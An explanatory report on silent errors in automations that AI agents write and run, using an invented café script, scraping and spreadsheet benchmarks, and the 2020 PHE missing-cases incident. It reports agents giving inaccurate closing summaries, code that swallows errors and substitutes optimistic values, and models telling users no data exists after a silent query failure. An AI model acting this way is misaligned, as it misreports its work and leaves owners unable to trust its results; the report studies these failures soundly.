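# Silent wrong results in end-user automations that run without errors

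## What a silent error is and why a clean run does not rule it out

An end-user automation is a script, workflow or agent task that does a job for its owner, once or on a schedule. The owner, or end user, is someone who does not program for a living and has a program made for their own purposes. Typical jobs are collecting prices from a website, adding up a folder of invoices or sending a weekly report. People used to build these automations in spreadsheets. Now they can describe the job in a sentence or two to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code by itself, and never look at the code.

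A silent error is a plausible but wrong result that arrives with no sign of failure. It can repeat every week for months because nothing prompts anyone to look. In a non-delivery, by contrast, the script crashes or stops with an error message and produces no result, so the owner knows about the problem.

### One run of the café script

A café owner asks an agent, "Every Monday, work out what last week's orders cost and email me the total." (The café and its figures are invented throughout.) The supplier's website lists 240 products on 12 pages of 20. The café's order sheet has 300 lines, each with a product code and a quantity. Delivery charges and credits for returned goods appear only on the supplier's PDF invoices. The agent writes a script that reads the prices from the website, reads the invoices, and joins the prices to the order lines. A join matches rows in two tables on a shared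 value, called the key, which here is the product code. The script then multiplies prices by quantities, adds up the total and emails it.

A scheduler starts the script on Monday at seven. The interpreter, the program that executes the code, first checks the syntax and would stop the run if a bracket were missing. The script then requests the web pages, and the supplier's server answers each request with a status code that shows whether the page was found. An invoice file that doesn't exist, or that the script has no permission to open, raises an error. Prices arrive from the website as text, and the script can convert "4.20" to a number but raises an error on "call us". The join fails if the order sheet has no column with the name the script uses. At the end, the mail server accepts the message, and the script returns an exit status to the operating system, a number that is zero by convention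 when a program finishes normally. The scheduler logs a success, and the owner reads the figure £4,318.60 in the email.

These checks test whether the machine could carry out each operation, not whether £4,318.60 is the correct cost of last week's orders. If the script had multiplied the quantities by the page numbers in the price list instead of the prices, it would still have run without errors, because it can multiply any two numbers.

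### Right according to whom

The intent is what the owner wanted, including whatever the request left unsaid. Semantic correctness means that the result matches the intent, not merely that the program runs.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines correctness formally. Let T be the set of all programs in some language, and U the subset that the user would accept. A program p is correct if and only if p ∈ U. U normally holds many programs, because a job can be done in many ways and some unnecessary steps are harmless. But only the user knows U, and the user does not know the programming language, so nobody can test whether p is in U. Writing the request down helps only partly. Let R be the set of programs that satisfy everything stated in the request. If the request is a good description, R contains all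 of U and usually many other programs. The paper's example, "Create a file at /some/path", does not specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. A program that is in R but not in U is wrong even though it satisfies the request.

This definition applies to programs, but the café owner gets a total, and whether a program is in U does not determine whether a particular total is right. A script that ignores credits for returned goods is outside U, yet it gives the right total in any week without returns. A script that worked in March can give a wrong total in June if the website has changed. A right total last week is therefore weaker evidence that this week's total is right than it seems.

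### Where a wrong total comes from

One source of silent errors is an ambiguous request. "What last week's orders cost" could mean orders the café placed last week or orders that arrived last week, with or without value added tax. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a smaller example, a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while dropping every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would ask which was meant or know from the context. Lahiri argues that a language model chooses based on patterns in its training data, which contain nothing about this user.

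In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do in this position. One task was originally to predict "count", a column in a table of bike rentals. They renamed the column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and asked for a prediction of "value". Across such tasks the agents often chose the wrong column, and they never flagged the ambiguity when they did. The code ran and the submissions were well formed. The agents were not invited to ask questions in this part of the experiment, so they may do better when a patient owner is available, but they could still have noted the problem in their answers.

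A program can also misread a clear request. Stoisser and colleagues define a task as ambiguous if the request and the data together admit more than one reading. If they admit only one and the program does something else, the program misread the request. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the tables without a rule for pairing the rows, so every row on the left was paired with every row on the right. This produced a tidy table of 25 rows and no error message. In the paper's audit of one data-analysis agent, 405 of 580 runs that scored zero had delivered wrong results that looked normal.

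A silent error can also occur when the request was clear and the program followed it, but the data was not what the program assumed. Suppose the supplier used to price oat milk by the carton, at £1.80, and now prices it by the case of six, at £10.80. The café ordered 12 cartons. The script multiplies 12 by 10.80 and adds £129.60 to the total instead of £21.60. Nobody changed the code, and the script raises no error because the new price is still a number.

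These types of error overlap in practice. If "per case" appears in small print on the website, for example, one could call the oat milk error a misreading. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Asking the owner before writing any code would settle the tax question, and comparing the code with the request would reveal an unpaired merge. Neither would catch the oat milk error, which requires checking the data at every run.

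### The oracle problem

The owner can find out that £4,318.60 is wrong only if they have another way of knowing what the total should be. Software testers call any procedure that decides whether a result is right an oracle. It can be a reference answer, a test or an expert. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem.

Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Work on testing commonly assumed that the tester had an oracle, a way to tell right output from wrong. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if applying one would take an extraordinary amount of time. Programs that people write because they do not have the answer are obvious candidates. The café script is a mild case, because the owner could price 300 order lines by hand, but doing so would take most of a day and make the script pointless.

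*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, though it may give no verdict on some of it. The survey compares D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and is unavailable except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An oracle that accepts any run with an exit status of zero is close to complete, since a run that produces the right total almost always ends normally, but it is far from sound, since runs with wrong totals end normally too.

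In the survey's terms, crash detection is an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of the program's purpose, so it works on nearly every program but catches only blatant faults. An oracle that could reject £4,318.60 would need some information about the café, though not a complete description. Partial oracles can check only some outputs. One example is the rule that the cost of a week's orders cannot be negative. Metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related runs, provides others.

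The researchers sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by type of oracle. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification, and in 245 it came from another artefact, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concerned implicit oracles. Only 56 dealt with having no automated oracle, which is roughly the café owner's situation.

A list can be partly right, and precision and recall measure how right it is. Precision is the share of returned items that belong in the answer. Recall is the share of items belonging in the answer that were returned. Suppose the owner asks which products went up in price this week, and ten did. The script returns eight, of which six went up. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Low recall is harder to notice than low precision, because the owner can find the two wrong items by checking the list but has to go back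 through all 240 products to find the four missing ones. If the script returns only a total, the owner can't see either problem.

### Owners as oracles

Barr and colleagues observe that when no automatic oracle is available, a person with informal knowledge of what the output should be has to check it. For an end-user automation, that person is the owner, and researchers have studied how well owners do this.

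*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) defines end-user programming by its purpose, which is to get a result mainly for personal use. By that definition, a professional developer who writes a quick helper script is also doing end-user programming. (This report uses "end users" more narrowly, for people who are not professional developers.) This purpose leads to a different attitude to quality. In the paper's comparison, professional work has explicit requirements and specifications, cautious testing and systematic debugging, while end-user work has implicit requirements and specifications, overconfident testing and opportunistic debugging. The end-user approach is understandable. A café owner wants to know what the milk cost, and writing a specification does not help to sell coffee. Often the owner could not write one beforehand, since requirements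 may become clear only while the program takes shape, as when a case price first turns up in the data.

In the spreadsheet studies that Ko and colleagues review, between 5% and 23% of end users' judgements about whether a value was right were wrong, and people were much more likely to pass a wrong value than to reject a right one. Seeing values appear at once, with no indication of whether they were correct, made people even more overconfident. Like the automation behind the café owner's Monday email, Microsoft Excel produces output even when a sheet contains errors, and Ko and colleagues suggest a link between this and the overconfidence.

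These percentages may not apply to agent-written scripts, because they come from spreadsheets, where users can at least click on the formulas. The owner of an agent-written script gets one number by email and usually cannot read the code behind it, so there is little reason to expect the owner to judge the result any better. Ko and colleagues also note that code people regard as throwaway often stays in use for a long time, and that others copy it for purposes its author never had in mind.

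### When the agent also reports on the result

In the older literature, end users wrote the formulas themselves. Lahiri argues that with an agent, users supervise the work instead of writing it, and often just consume the result, so they no longer do the review that used to catch deviations from what they intended. Two other changes make a clean run less informative.

The code itself may hide failures. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, argues that such code consistently tends to absorb errors and carry on, for instance by catching every exception (the signal a program raises when an operation fails) and returning an optimistic value. If a product's price is listed as "call us", a naive script crashes and the owner receives no total. A handler that substitutes zero for any unreadable price seems to make the script more robust. But the script then runs to the end,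 exits with status zero, and leaves that product out of the total without alerting the owner.

The message that comes with a result can also be wrong. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), a study of web applications that people build by prompting an agent, gives the example of a shop where a valid promotional code brings up the words "Discount applied!" but the total doesn't change. The code displays the message but lacks the line that should save the new total. An agent's closing summary ("I matched all 300 order lines and emailed the total") can be wrong in a similar way. *Between the Commits* (2026), which examined what coding agents stated while they developed one codebase, found errors in about 1 in 18 of the checkable facts and in roughly one in every four or five responses. That study covered software development, not weekly café totals, but its findings are reason enough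 not to treat the summary as proof that the result is correct.

The summary is not independent of the code either. If the agent took "cost" to include tax when it wrote the script, it will probably do the same when it describes the result, and the description will match the total. Tests can have the same fault. Vir and colleagues point out that automatic test generators derive the expected output from what the code currently does. A test that an agent builds from the café script in this way will check that the oat milk costs £129.60, and it will pass.

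## Incomplete collection: missing pages, rows and records

A script that collects data can also leave products out. Suppose the café script reads only the first 10 of the supplier's 12 pages. It collects 200 products instead of 240, each with the right code and price. Precision is 100% (200/200), but recall is 83% (200/240).

If the supplier sorts its products by name, the missing 40 might be everything from syrup to yoghurt. If last week's 300 order lines are spread evenly over the products, 50 of them have no price. A join that drops unmatched rows leaves those 50 lines out of the total, so the figure in the email is roughly a sixth too low.

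### Why checking the returned rows finds nothing

If a careful owner compared 20 rows of the price list with the supplier's website, all 20 would be correct. All 200 rows in the list would be correct too, because the error is that other rows are missing.

A script's owner can judge its precision, the share of returned items that belong in the answer, by checking every returned item or a sample. Recall is the share of all items belonging in the answer that the script returned. Calculating it requires the complete set of those items, which the owner usually doesn't have, since the script was meant to collect it.

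It works better to check in the other direction, by picking products on the website and looking for them in the list. With 40 of 240 products missing, ten random picks include at least one missing product about 84% of the time. But the picks must come from the whole catalogue, because an owner who takes all ten from the first page will find them all in the list. Many jobs have no catalogue to pick from. For example, someone who wants a list of all the wholesalers in the county that stock oat milk can't draw a random sample of them.

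A trusted count is sometimes enough to detect missing rows. If every returned row is right and none is a duplicate, recall is |S| / |A|, the number of rows returned divided by the number that exist. Comparing the number of rows returned with the "240 products" stated at the top of the supplier's page would therefore reveal the gap. A program can make that comparison if it is told to.

### How a scraper loses records without an error

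A scraper is a script that collects data from web pages. It requests a page, finds the items on it, saves them and moves on to the next page. It can lose records at any of these steps.

A script that reads a catalogue page by page needs a rule for when to stop. The café script might request pages 1, 2, 3 and so on until one arrives without products. If the supplier's server is overloaded and returns an empty page 11, the script stops there, though the catalogue continues to page 12. A script with the number 10 written into its code, because the catalogue once had 10 pages, never requests page 11. Repeated pages can also hide missing ones by keeping the row count correct. For example, a script that receives page 10 three times and never reaches pages 11 and 12 returns the expected 240 rows, with 40 products missing.

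Many online shops send the first batch of products and rely on code in the page to fetch more as the visitor scrolls. A simple downloader doesn't run that code, so it misses the later products. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) compared such a downloader with a full browser on pages where both received content. With the downloader, the median page kept 98.5% of its text, but 17.3% of pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and facts. Other pages came with status code 200, which signals success, but had no usable content. The largest group of these were shells and partial pages, typically with a menu and a footer but no product or listing.

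Next, the script finds the products on the page using a selector, a pattern such as "every list item labelled product". If the supplier puts special offers in a box with a different label, the selector might match only 17 of the 20 products on a page. The script saves those 17 and continues, because it contains no rule that there should be 20. Benchmarks of text extraction show only part of this problem. In *WCXB* (2026), the best rule-based system scored 0.932 on news articles but 0.859 across all types of page. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. It measures how well a system extracts text from single pages, so even a perfect score would not show whether a scraper had collected all 12 pages of a catalogue.

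Websites also block scrapers. A server can refuse a request with a status code such as 403 (forbidden) or 429 (too many requests), and a script can raise an error when it gets one. The simple downloader in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* received refusals like these on 21.5% of all pages. Other sites return status code 200 (OK) with a page that asks visitors to prove they are human. The café script would search that page for products, find none and stop, as if the catalogue had ended.

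Commercial scrapers have the same problems, but they also have staff to fix them. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for judging the quality of scraped data, describes a price-monitoring firm whose full-time engineers generally repair failed scrapes within hours. The paper considers data from academic projects more likely to be incomplete because those projects rarely have anyone watching full-time. A café owner is less able than either to notice and repair a failed scrape.

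### WebLists: how much of a list agents bring back

*WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) measured recall directly on 200 tasks, four for each of 50 websites from the Forbes list of leading cloud companies. An agent had to collect the company's blog posts, its customer testimonials, all its job postings, or only the postings in one category or location. For each task, the researchers found the first page of data by hand and wrote a script that extracted the correct list from up to five pages. Company websites change from day to day, so they ran the script to get an up-to-date answer before running the agent. The scoring was lenient, since an item counted as found if it matched the reference in one column, such as the link.

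They averaged precision and recall over the websites (all figures in per cent):

| Method | Precision, all tasks | Recall, all tasks | Precision, all job postings | Recall, all job postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with web search | 19.6 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Agent-E | 44.3 | 12.1 | 50.0 | 17.3 |
| Wilbur | 82.0 | 30.5 | 95.2 | 18.7 |
| BardeenAgent without its selector model | 70.9 | 35.6 | 78.5 | 25.0 |
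| BardeenAgent | 72.5 | 66.2 | 87.0 | 86.8 |

Wilbur, the best of the earlier web agents, missed four out of five job postings when it compiled lists of them. About one in 20 of the entries it did list was wrong, and checking those entries would not have revealed that any postings were missing.

Bohra and colleagues attribute the low recall to early termination. Wilbur and Agent-E work through a website page by page. On each page, one model chooses the next action and another checks the outcome, and either can make a mistake that ends the run. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting from any page to the next. It would reach page 12 of the supplier's catalogue in 57% of runs (0.95 to the power of 11) and collect about 77% of the products on average. Precision would stay at 100%, because stopping early adds no wrong rows.

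The results fit this explanation. Wilbur's recall was 62.5% when it had to collect only the postings in one category, where the reference lists averaged about 22 rows. It fell to 18.7% when Wilbur had to collect all postings, with about 110 rows per list. Telling the agents to "visit every page" raised the cost, but they still did not get through the whole list.

BardeenAgent, which the researchers built themselves, navigates to the list, extracts the first item and records each action with a selector that should fit the other items. It then turns the recording into an ordinary program that loops over all items and pages. The model makes no more decisions for a long list than for a short one, so a long list gives it no more chances to stop early. Across the whole benchmark, BardeenAgent returned 8,269 correct rows and Wilbur returned 1,269, out of about 12,100 in the reference lists.

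The tradeoff was lower precision, 72.5% against Wilbur's 82.0%. An over-general selector picks up menu links and advertisements along with the blog posts, and a wrongly set filter returns the jobs in every category. This may still be worthwhile for an owner, because a reader can spot an advertisement in the list and a second pass could remove it, while a missing row can't be noticed by reading the list.

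The researchers also ran BardeenAgent without its selector model, the component that writes a selector when a list is split up, such as job postings under separate department headings. Precision hardly changed, from 72.5% to 70.9%, but recall fell from 66.2% to 35.6%. A user comparing the two versions' output would have thought them about equally good.

These scores are dated because the agents ran mainly on GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old. Most of the researchers worked at Bardeen, the company behind BardeenAgent, and they adjusted the instructions for each type of job. The five-page limit probably raised the scores of the page-by-page agents, which would have missed even more of a longer list.

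### Later measurements

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, did no better on the job postings. Bohra and colleagues measured its precision at 41% and its recall at 8%. It returned no postings for 20 of the 50 companies, though an owner would at least have seen that failure.

*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, January 2026) is a benchmark closer to the café owner's situation. It tested what people with only basic technical skills can scrape from 35 websites, using either scripts written by a language model or agents that do the whole job. On simple pages, both agents succeeded every time, while the scripts succeeded in 93% or 82% of runs, depending on the programming library. On more complex public pages, one agent still succeeded every time and the other, Claude, succeeded in 57% of runs. These results are weak evidence about missing rows, because the prompts in the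 paper's appendix tell the agents to load each home page, look for a known word or a visible title, and record success or failure themselves. An agent could get a perfect score without collecting a single record, even though the paper defines success as complete and correct output.

*Ko-WideSearch* (2026) better shows how far models have come. It tested 20 models on filling 228 tables from the live Korean web, where each table had a complete set of items. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 92.8% for naming the items that belong in a table, which requires a recall of at least about 87%. In WebLists, BardeenAgent reached that recall only on the full lists of job postings and averaged 66.2% over all tasks, though the two benchmarks set different tasks. GPT-5.5's F1 for whole rows was only 53.7%. By mid-2026, then, a strong model could find most of the members of a set and still get many of their details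 wrong or leave them out.

Knowing when to stop searching remains difficult. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for exhaustive lists, describes this as perhaps the most critical skill it tests, ahead of gathering items from many sources and merging duplicates. An agent that has found 40 clinical trials cannot tell from those 40 whether there is a forty-first. *PatchScout* (2026) compared agents that end their own search with a crawler that runs until its budget runs out. The crawler kept finding new websites on the chosen topic after the agents had stopped, although more slowly as fewer remained.

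### Tabs, filters and pictures: GDP.xlsx

Files can hide records too. By default, pandas, the Python library that scripts commonly use for tables, reads only the first tab of a workbook. A filter hides rows without deleting them, so a person looking at the sheet misses them, as does any program that copies only the visible cells.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests how well agents answer questions about such files. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests of the kind they would send to a colleague, each with a complete file. The files are 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files (tables stored as plain text), with 2.18 million filled cells in all. The requests are short, and 58 never use the word "tab" or "sheet". In 41 tasks, the agent has to combine information from several tabs. In 21, the answer depends on layout or on features such as colours, strikethrough and comments, most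 of which disappear when a script loads only the values.

Each task has between 3 and 30 yes-or-no criteria, about 11 on average. A completeness criterion requires every item of a set, and an exclusivity criterion forbids any item outside it. In the 39 tasks that have both, the agent must reach 100% recall and precision. Another agent judges the answers and can open the file and run code to verify them.

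An answer's reward r is the fraction of its K criteria that it meets, and the answer passes only if r = 1. About a third of the 791 criteria are ones that an empty answer would almost always meet, such as "if the response includes a correct tenancy, it should state which premises it covers". An answer that leaves out a tenancy cannot fail any criterion of this kind about that tenancy. The average r would therefore overstate the quality of incomplete answers, whereas under the pass rule one missed item is enough to fail.

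The researchers tested 20 model configurations, with five attempts per task. An agent had up to an hour and could use Python and spreadsheet software, but had no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%, and the median was 19.3%.

The benchmark's tasks are based on work that AI models had already failed at and leave out requests that models handle easily, so the results do not show that agents fail on most spreadsheet questions. An attempt must also meet every criterion to pass, so a small error rate on each criterion can produce a high failure rate overall. An agent with a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of the time. Attempts can also fail for reasons other than an omission, such as a wrong calculation, so the pass rates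 do not measure the share of answers that were incomplete.

For omissions, the four failed attempts that Garre and colleagues analysed are more informative:

- One request concerned tenancies with discounts about to end or with break clauses, which let a tenant leave early, that could still be used. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine, with no wrong entry. The other three qualified only through a break clause, on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them.
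- A healthcare request asked for the codes that mark patients as housebound. GPT 6 Astra gave three of the eight, each with the right value. The missing five were in the same data dictionary. It also failed to mention that the baseline form has no field for arthritis, the other condition in the request.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a particular electrical cabinet in an equipment register. It named a different one, because the label of the right cabinet appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.
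- In a tracker of product certifications, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products as ready when only one was. It stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, but another tab did.

The tenancy and housebound answers have perfect precision, but their recall is 67% and 38%. The certification answer shows that incomplete reading can also add a wrong item, when the unread part holds the reason to exclude it. All the evidence was accessible. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and image in a workbook. Four attempts are too few to establish how common each type of failure is, but they show that capable models leave out items even when they have the complete files.

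### Public Health England's missing cases

One of the best-documented cases of incomplete collection involved no AI. In autumn 2020, laboratories sent positive COVID-19 results to Public Health England (PHE), the national public health agency. An automated process passed them to the systems behind the public daily figures and to the contact tracers, who asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, his statement of 5 October, Health Secretary Hancock told Parliament that 15,841 positive results from the previous eight days were missing from the daily figures. The contact tracers had not received them either, although the patients had got their results as normal.

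The incomplete figures had looked more believable than the corrected ones. According to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*, the dashboard showed 6,968 new cases on 2 October but was missing another 4,786 due that day. Its recall was therefore 59%. England's daily count had averaged 4,853 in the week before the discovery. With the backlog added, it jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 the day after.

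Accounts of the cause differ. Clark (2020), who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, cited reports that PHE had used XLS, an old Excel format with a fixed number of rows. According to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*, the laboratories' text files were loaded into XLS templates that held about 65,000 rows, or around 1,400 cases, and any further cases were left off. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Baroness Harding, who led the contact-tracing service, denied that an old format was to blame. She said that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold as testing increased, so the process had not uploaded them.

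The process lost the most data when there was the most to report, whether it cut off rows or skipped whole files. Three quarters of the missing cases, 11,968, should have been reported in the last three days. A size limit can go unnoticed for months while volumes are low, then hide part of the increase when they start to rise. PHE began splitting large files as a quick fix.

The consequences are disputed. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared 315 areas of England that the error affected to different degrees, largely by chance. Infections and deaths later rose more in the areas with more late referrals. The paper estimated that the error was associated with between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths, but warned against taking these numbers literally, because infections spread between areas and do not grow linearly.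 The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), instead reports that cases that tracers handled properly were associated with 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks than the missed cases.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected people individually and found much less harm. Contact tracing for them finished about three days later than for other cases at the time. Among people outside the household whom an infected contact had met, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. The researchers argue that the earlier estimate may be too high, partly because it was based on test dates instead of the actual list of affected cases.

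Several of them worked at the UK Health Security Agency, which took over this work from PHE, so they were not entirely disinterested. Their method could also count only infections among reported contacts, and tracing was complete for just 51% of the first contacts in the affected group. Still, they had the records of the people concerned, so their study is the better guide to what happened to those people. It is weaker evidence about infections that spread beyond the contacts on file, and the large estimate depends on those infections.

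## Stale data and scheduled runs that quietly stop working

A scheduled script that worked when the agent wrote it can give wrong results a few months later, even if nobody has changed the code. Suppose an American importer buys furniture from Italy. Every Monday, a script fetches the price of a euro in dollars and writes it into a spreadsheet that uses it to convert the supplier's invoices. On 8 June the rate is 1.08. By 29 June it has risen to 1.12, but the spreadsheet still holds 1.08, so a 10,000-euro invoice that day appears as 10,800 dollars instead of 11,200. Because 1.08 is a plausible rate, the error is easy to miss, and the importer sets aside 400 dollars too little.

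### Which date reveals stale data

Three dates matter here. The event time is when the value was true in the world, such as the day on which the euro cost 1.08 dollars. The fetch time is when the script got the value from its source, and the run time is when the job ran. Normally all three fall on the same day. They come apart in different ways depending on what went wrong:

| What happened | Job last ran | Data fetched | Rate dates from |
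|---|---|---|---|
| Everything worked | 29 June | 29 June | 29 June |
| The website stopped updating | 29 June | 29 June | 8 June |
| The script reread a saved copy | 29 June | 8 June | 8 June |
| The job stopped running | 8 June | 8 June | 8 June |

The run time shows only whether the job has stopped. The fetch time also shows whether the script reused a cache, a copy saved to avoid downloading the same data again. But if the website has stopped updating, the script really did download the rate on 29 June, and only the event time shows that the rate is old. The importer would see this from a note in the spreadsheet that reads "rate of 8 June", whereas "updated 29 June" would be wrongly reassuring.

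Data with an old event time can still be correct. If a supplier changes prices once a year, its January price list is still right in November. A script can enforce a maximum age for data. *Data Facts* (2026) found that agents with such a rule made fewer decisions on stale data, though they still accepted values that had changed within the permitted age.

Many web pages and exported files carry no event time, so people look at when a file was last modified, but that date can change when the data hasn't. *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (Verma, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of more than 200,000 tables at LinkedIn, where routine maintenance such as merging small files registered as a change to the data. To filter these out, the team had to record which program made each change. Similarly, opening an old price list and saving it again makes its prices look recent.

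Verma and colleagues propose a rule that the newest event in a table may be at most two hours old when a program writes the table. This would reject a three-week-old rate that a job writes as if it were new. But the rule applies only when a program writes something, so it would not catch a job that stopped altogether. It is also hard to judge whether a table is late, because even LinkedIn's "daily" tables arrived at very irregular times.

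Fresh data can also be wrong. In one LinkedIn incident, an old process marked every record in an important table as inactive and dropped about 3% of the rows, which affected 17 applications. According to the internal review, nobody had set up freshness alerts. Verma and colleagues think that tracking write times would have exposed the problem within minutes, but it is unclear why it would have, since the bad records were new.

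Agents can reuse old data even without a cache, because earlier lookup results stay in the conversation. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations, varied how much time passed before the user's last question, and asked people whether the agent should look the answer up again. They averaged the share of needed lookups each model made and the share of unneeded ones it skipped, so guessing would score 50%. The models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Models newer than those tested in 2025 may do better.

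An agent's long-term memory creates a similar risk. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a remembered fact has gone out of date. Models that recognised that a fact was outdated did not always apply the new one. For example, an agent might acknowledge that the café has changed suppliers and still open the old supplier's price list.

### Sources that change

A source can also keep updating but change its form or its meaning. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) distinguishes structural changes from semantic ones. In its example of a structural change, the column "Fixation-X" becomes "Fixation-Screen-X", and the program breaks because it can't find the old name. After a semantic change, like the supplier's switch to case prices for oat milk, the column keeps its name but its values change, and the program keeps running.

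A smaller change is harder to notice. Suppose the café gets a 10% discount and the supplier's website shows list prices. The script reads £4.00 for a bag of sugar syrup and correctly calculates £3.60. Then the supplier starts showing logged-in customers their own prices. The script now reads £3.60, takes off another 10% and uses £3.24. The column is still called "price", and a 10% price drop is not unusual.

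Companies have this problem too, in data pipelines, where each step passes its output to the next. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) attributes a large fraction of pipeline errors to columns that disappear, change type or shift in meaning. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) adds that the source's owners often give no notice, and also lists changes to a source's export schedule. If the café's supplier moved its weekly price file from Sunday night to Monday noon, a script that runs at seven on Monday morning would always use last week's prices.

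A company can ask its own departments to announce changes, but a supplier has no reason to warn a café owner whose script reads its website, and may not know the script exists. *Co-Scraper* (2026) notes that even renaming a label in a page's HTML can invalidate working extraction rules.

### Errors that the code hides

The importer's rate could have gone stale because of a common precaution, in which the script uses the last saved rate if its request for the current one fails. That is sensible when the rate service is down for an hour. But suppose the service starts to require a paid account on 9 June. Every request from then on raises an error, which the script catches. The job still runs on 15, 22 and 29 June, but it enters 1.08 in the spreadsheet each time, and the importer never sees an error message.

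Programmers call this swallowing an error. *AIRA* tested whether AI-written code does it more often by running an automatic scanner on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 files by human programmers, matched by language and size. The scanner flagged 263 cases of suspect exception handling in the AI files and 185 in the human files.

The paper suggests that training is the cause, because human raters penalize a crash more than a degraded result, but it does not test this. The scanner flags suspicious patterns and does not determine whether each one is a mistake. The comparison also did not match files by type of software, which could account for part of the gap. For scattered fallbacks, a pattern closer to the importer's saved rate, the groups were nearly equal, with 33 findings against 35. The habit may be somewhat more common in AI-written code, but human programmers have it too.

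Testing often misses these parts of a program. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 sets of code changes that five coding agents submitted. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested, and tests missed up to 86% of it in Java and up to 81% in Python. To test the importer's fallback, somebody has to make the rate service fail on purpose, which is easy to forget when the service works.

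This happens to specialists too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, reports that a model rejected one of the researchers' settings with an error, which their test program suppressed. Every task stopped after a single call to the model, yet the run finished and left a plausible log. In a separate integration, part of the code never saved anything to the agent's memory, which stayed empty without causing a visible error.

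### Runs that find nothing

Suppose the café's supplier stops emailing invoices and puts them on a customer portal. The script looks for new PDFs, finds none, adds no delivery charges or credits to the total and ends normally, just as it would in a week with no invoices.

The same ambiguity affects online data services that programs query through an API, an interface for requests from other software. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and company size. A search for the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned none, because the service didn't recognize that term. With the size written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size filter. Each reply had status code 200 and no error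 message.

Li and colleagues then sent 219 altered queries to services from 27 vendors. Where a service's technical description listed the permitted values in a form software could check, all 111 bad queries they scored produced a proper error. Where only prose described the values, 44 of 61 failed silently. The experiment changed the queries, not the services, but a script that had worked for a year could also fail silently if a vendor renamed a category.

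When an unsuitable search term led to a silent failure, the twelve language models tested noticed in 12% of cases and never repaired the query. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no matching data existed. The researchers deliberately set up these failures, using services that did not publish their full vocabulary, so the rates would be too high for ordinary queries. The researchers work for Monid, a company that sells access to many such services through one interface, and all the tested services came from its catalogue.

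### What "succeeded" means in a scheduler

An owner who wonders whether a job still works will probably check its status. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code, its coding agent, save a prompt and run it on a schedule in the cloud. According to Anthropic's documentation, the outcomes Succeeded, Failed and Cancelled describe "how the session ended, not whether Claude completed the work". A run counts as Succeeded if the session ended and Claude Code reported no failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript, the detailed record of the run. The list of past runs labels failed runs "Error" and leaves successful ones unlabeled. When Anthropic still called these tasks routines, a green status similarly meant that the session had started and exited without an infrastructure error.

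By default, a scheduled task can reach only a list of approved websites, mostly ones that programmers need. The café's job would fail to reach the supplier's website until the owner added the address to the list, and the run could still count as a success. The agent may well explain the problem in the transcript, but the owner would have to open it to see the explanation.

Scheduled runs can also fail to start. If a task's connection to GitHub, the code-hosting service, has expired, Anthropic's scheduler skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. A weekly job could miss one Monday and be turned off before the next. Anthropic says tasks on the user's own computer start only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

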